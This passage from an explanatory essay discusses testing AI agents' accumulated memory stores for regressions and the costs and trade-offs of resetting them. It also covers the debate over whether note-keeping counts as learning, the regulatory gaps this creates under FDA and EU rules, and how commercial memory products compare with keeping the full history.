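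The most direct evidence comes from repeating the release test with the store loaded. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, provide a method. They run the same system on the same tasks with and without its accumulated experience, and define the gain on task t as

gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(without experience),

where r is the score. A negative gain means that the experience did harm. As with any new version, the developer should also count regressions. Some tasks would switch from pass to fail by chance, so the developer needs to repeat the version without memory to see how often this happens.

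The test tasks must differ from the ones that produced the notes, or the store will contain the answers. Saving should also be turned off during the test so that the test doesn't change the store. Cost is the main obstacle. The best system that Asawa and colleagues tested cost about $30 for a full run. A company with 1,000 customers, each with a separate store, would pay about $30,000 to test every store once, and more for the comparison runs. It could spend less by testing only shared stores, or those that had changed most.

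Resetting the store is the simplest option and the only one that restores the tested system without a new test. It also erases what users have taught the agent. At the simulated bank, a reset after the fourth trial would probably have cut the number of tasks Mistral Large solved from 23 back to about 9.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a less drastic reset, in which the developer keeps the original records of conversations and corrections but occasionally discards the summaries and writes new ones from all the records in a single pass. This avoids repeated rewriting, which caused most of the harm in their puzzles. However, the developer has to store far more data, including customers' conversations, which may be private, and test the new summaries before anyone relies on them.

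For a bank, immediate learning isn't worth giving up testing, because a wrong rule in a shared store of notes could affect many customers before anyone noticed. It seems better to build a new numbered version of the store each week from the original records and test it on separate tasks. A programmer's personal assistant could reasonably save notes at once, because its mistakes affect one person, who can read and delete the notes.

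### Whether this counts as learning

The argument for calling note-keeping learning is that the agent's behaviour improves with experience and the improvement lasts. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that the older research definition relies on outdated assumptions, including that a system's abilities are stored in its parameters. The paper replaces "sequential parameter learning" with "continual capability evolution", which includes changes to the software and stored text around a model. On this view, the agent has learned the bank's rule about lost cards if it follows the rule next time, whether the rule is stored in its weights or in a file.

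*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) takes the opposite view. It separates methods that change a model's weights (θ) from methods that change its context (C), and counts only the first as weight-based learning. An agent has to retrieve a skill stored in a file before using it, and the frozen model can combine stored skills in new ways only with the abilities it already had.

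Experiments give each side some support. At the simulated bank, notes on earlier tasks helped little with new ones, as one would expect from a memo. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' tests, records of earlier tasks did improve results on different tasks, so stored text can be useful for more than repeating an answer. But those tasks shared a setting, and neither experiment shows that notes about banking make a model better at reasoning in general.

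If "agent" means the model together with its stored notes, it seems most accurate to say that the agent learns and the model does not. This is the second of the field's three senses of learning, in which a unit adds to its records. The claim that "the AI learns from your team" is true of many products in this sense, but it does not imply that the underlying model is becoming more capable.

How an agent's notes are described can affect which rules apply. A diagnostic assistant that saved notes about past cases would have frozen parameters, but it would not meet the FDA's definition of "locked" if the notes counted as part of the algorithm. If they counted only as input, the assistant could remain "locked" while its advice changed from month to month.

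European rules leave a similar gap. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act gives no technical definition separating fine-tuning from other modifications to a model. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models use a threshold of one-third of the original training computation, which critics say could miss techniques that use little computation but change behaviour substantially. Saving a note involves no training computation, so a store of notes could grow indefinitely without reaching such a threshold. A rule based on changes in behaviour would cover both notes and weights, and regulators could apply it without deciding what counts as learning.

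If a customer's correction turns out to be false, the bank can also delete the note and any summaries based on it. Removing the effect of one example from a model's weights is much harder, and further training can cause catastrophic forgetting. According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), forgetting tends to get worse the further an update moves the model.

### What developers offer

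In 2026, products that learn from use mostly do so by storing text. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* describes external stores as the default for widely deployed agents and says that it is still uncommon for agents to learn from experience by updating their weights. Spark provides a store that several agents can share, and its software filters new entries, merges duplicates and removes old entries. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and retrieves the most relevant ones. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex automatically condense long conversations. Updating a deployed agent's weights from its own experience is still mainly a research subject, although Mirtaheri and colleagues mention one system, CLaaS, that does it.

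These products do not always do better than keeping the whole history in the context. Asawa and colleagues measured gain as a share of the improvement still available to each system. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 achieved 20.2% and the plain history 20.1%, at almost the same cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code achieved 23.9% and the plain history 25.4%, the highest of any system they tested. Keeping the whole history is impossible once it no longer fits in the context. Their tests were also much shorter than months of daily use, with at most a few dozen tasks in most series.
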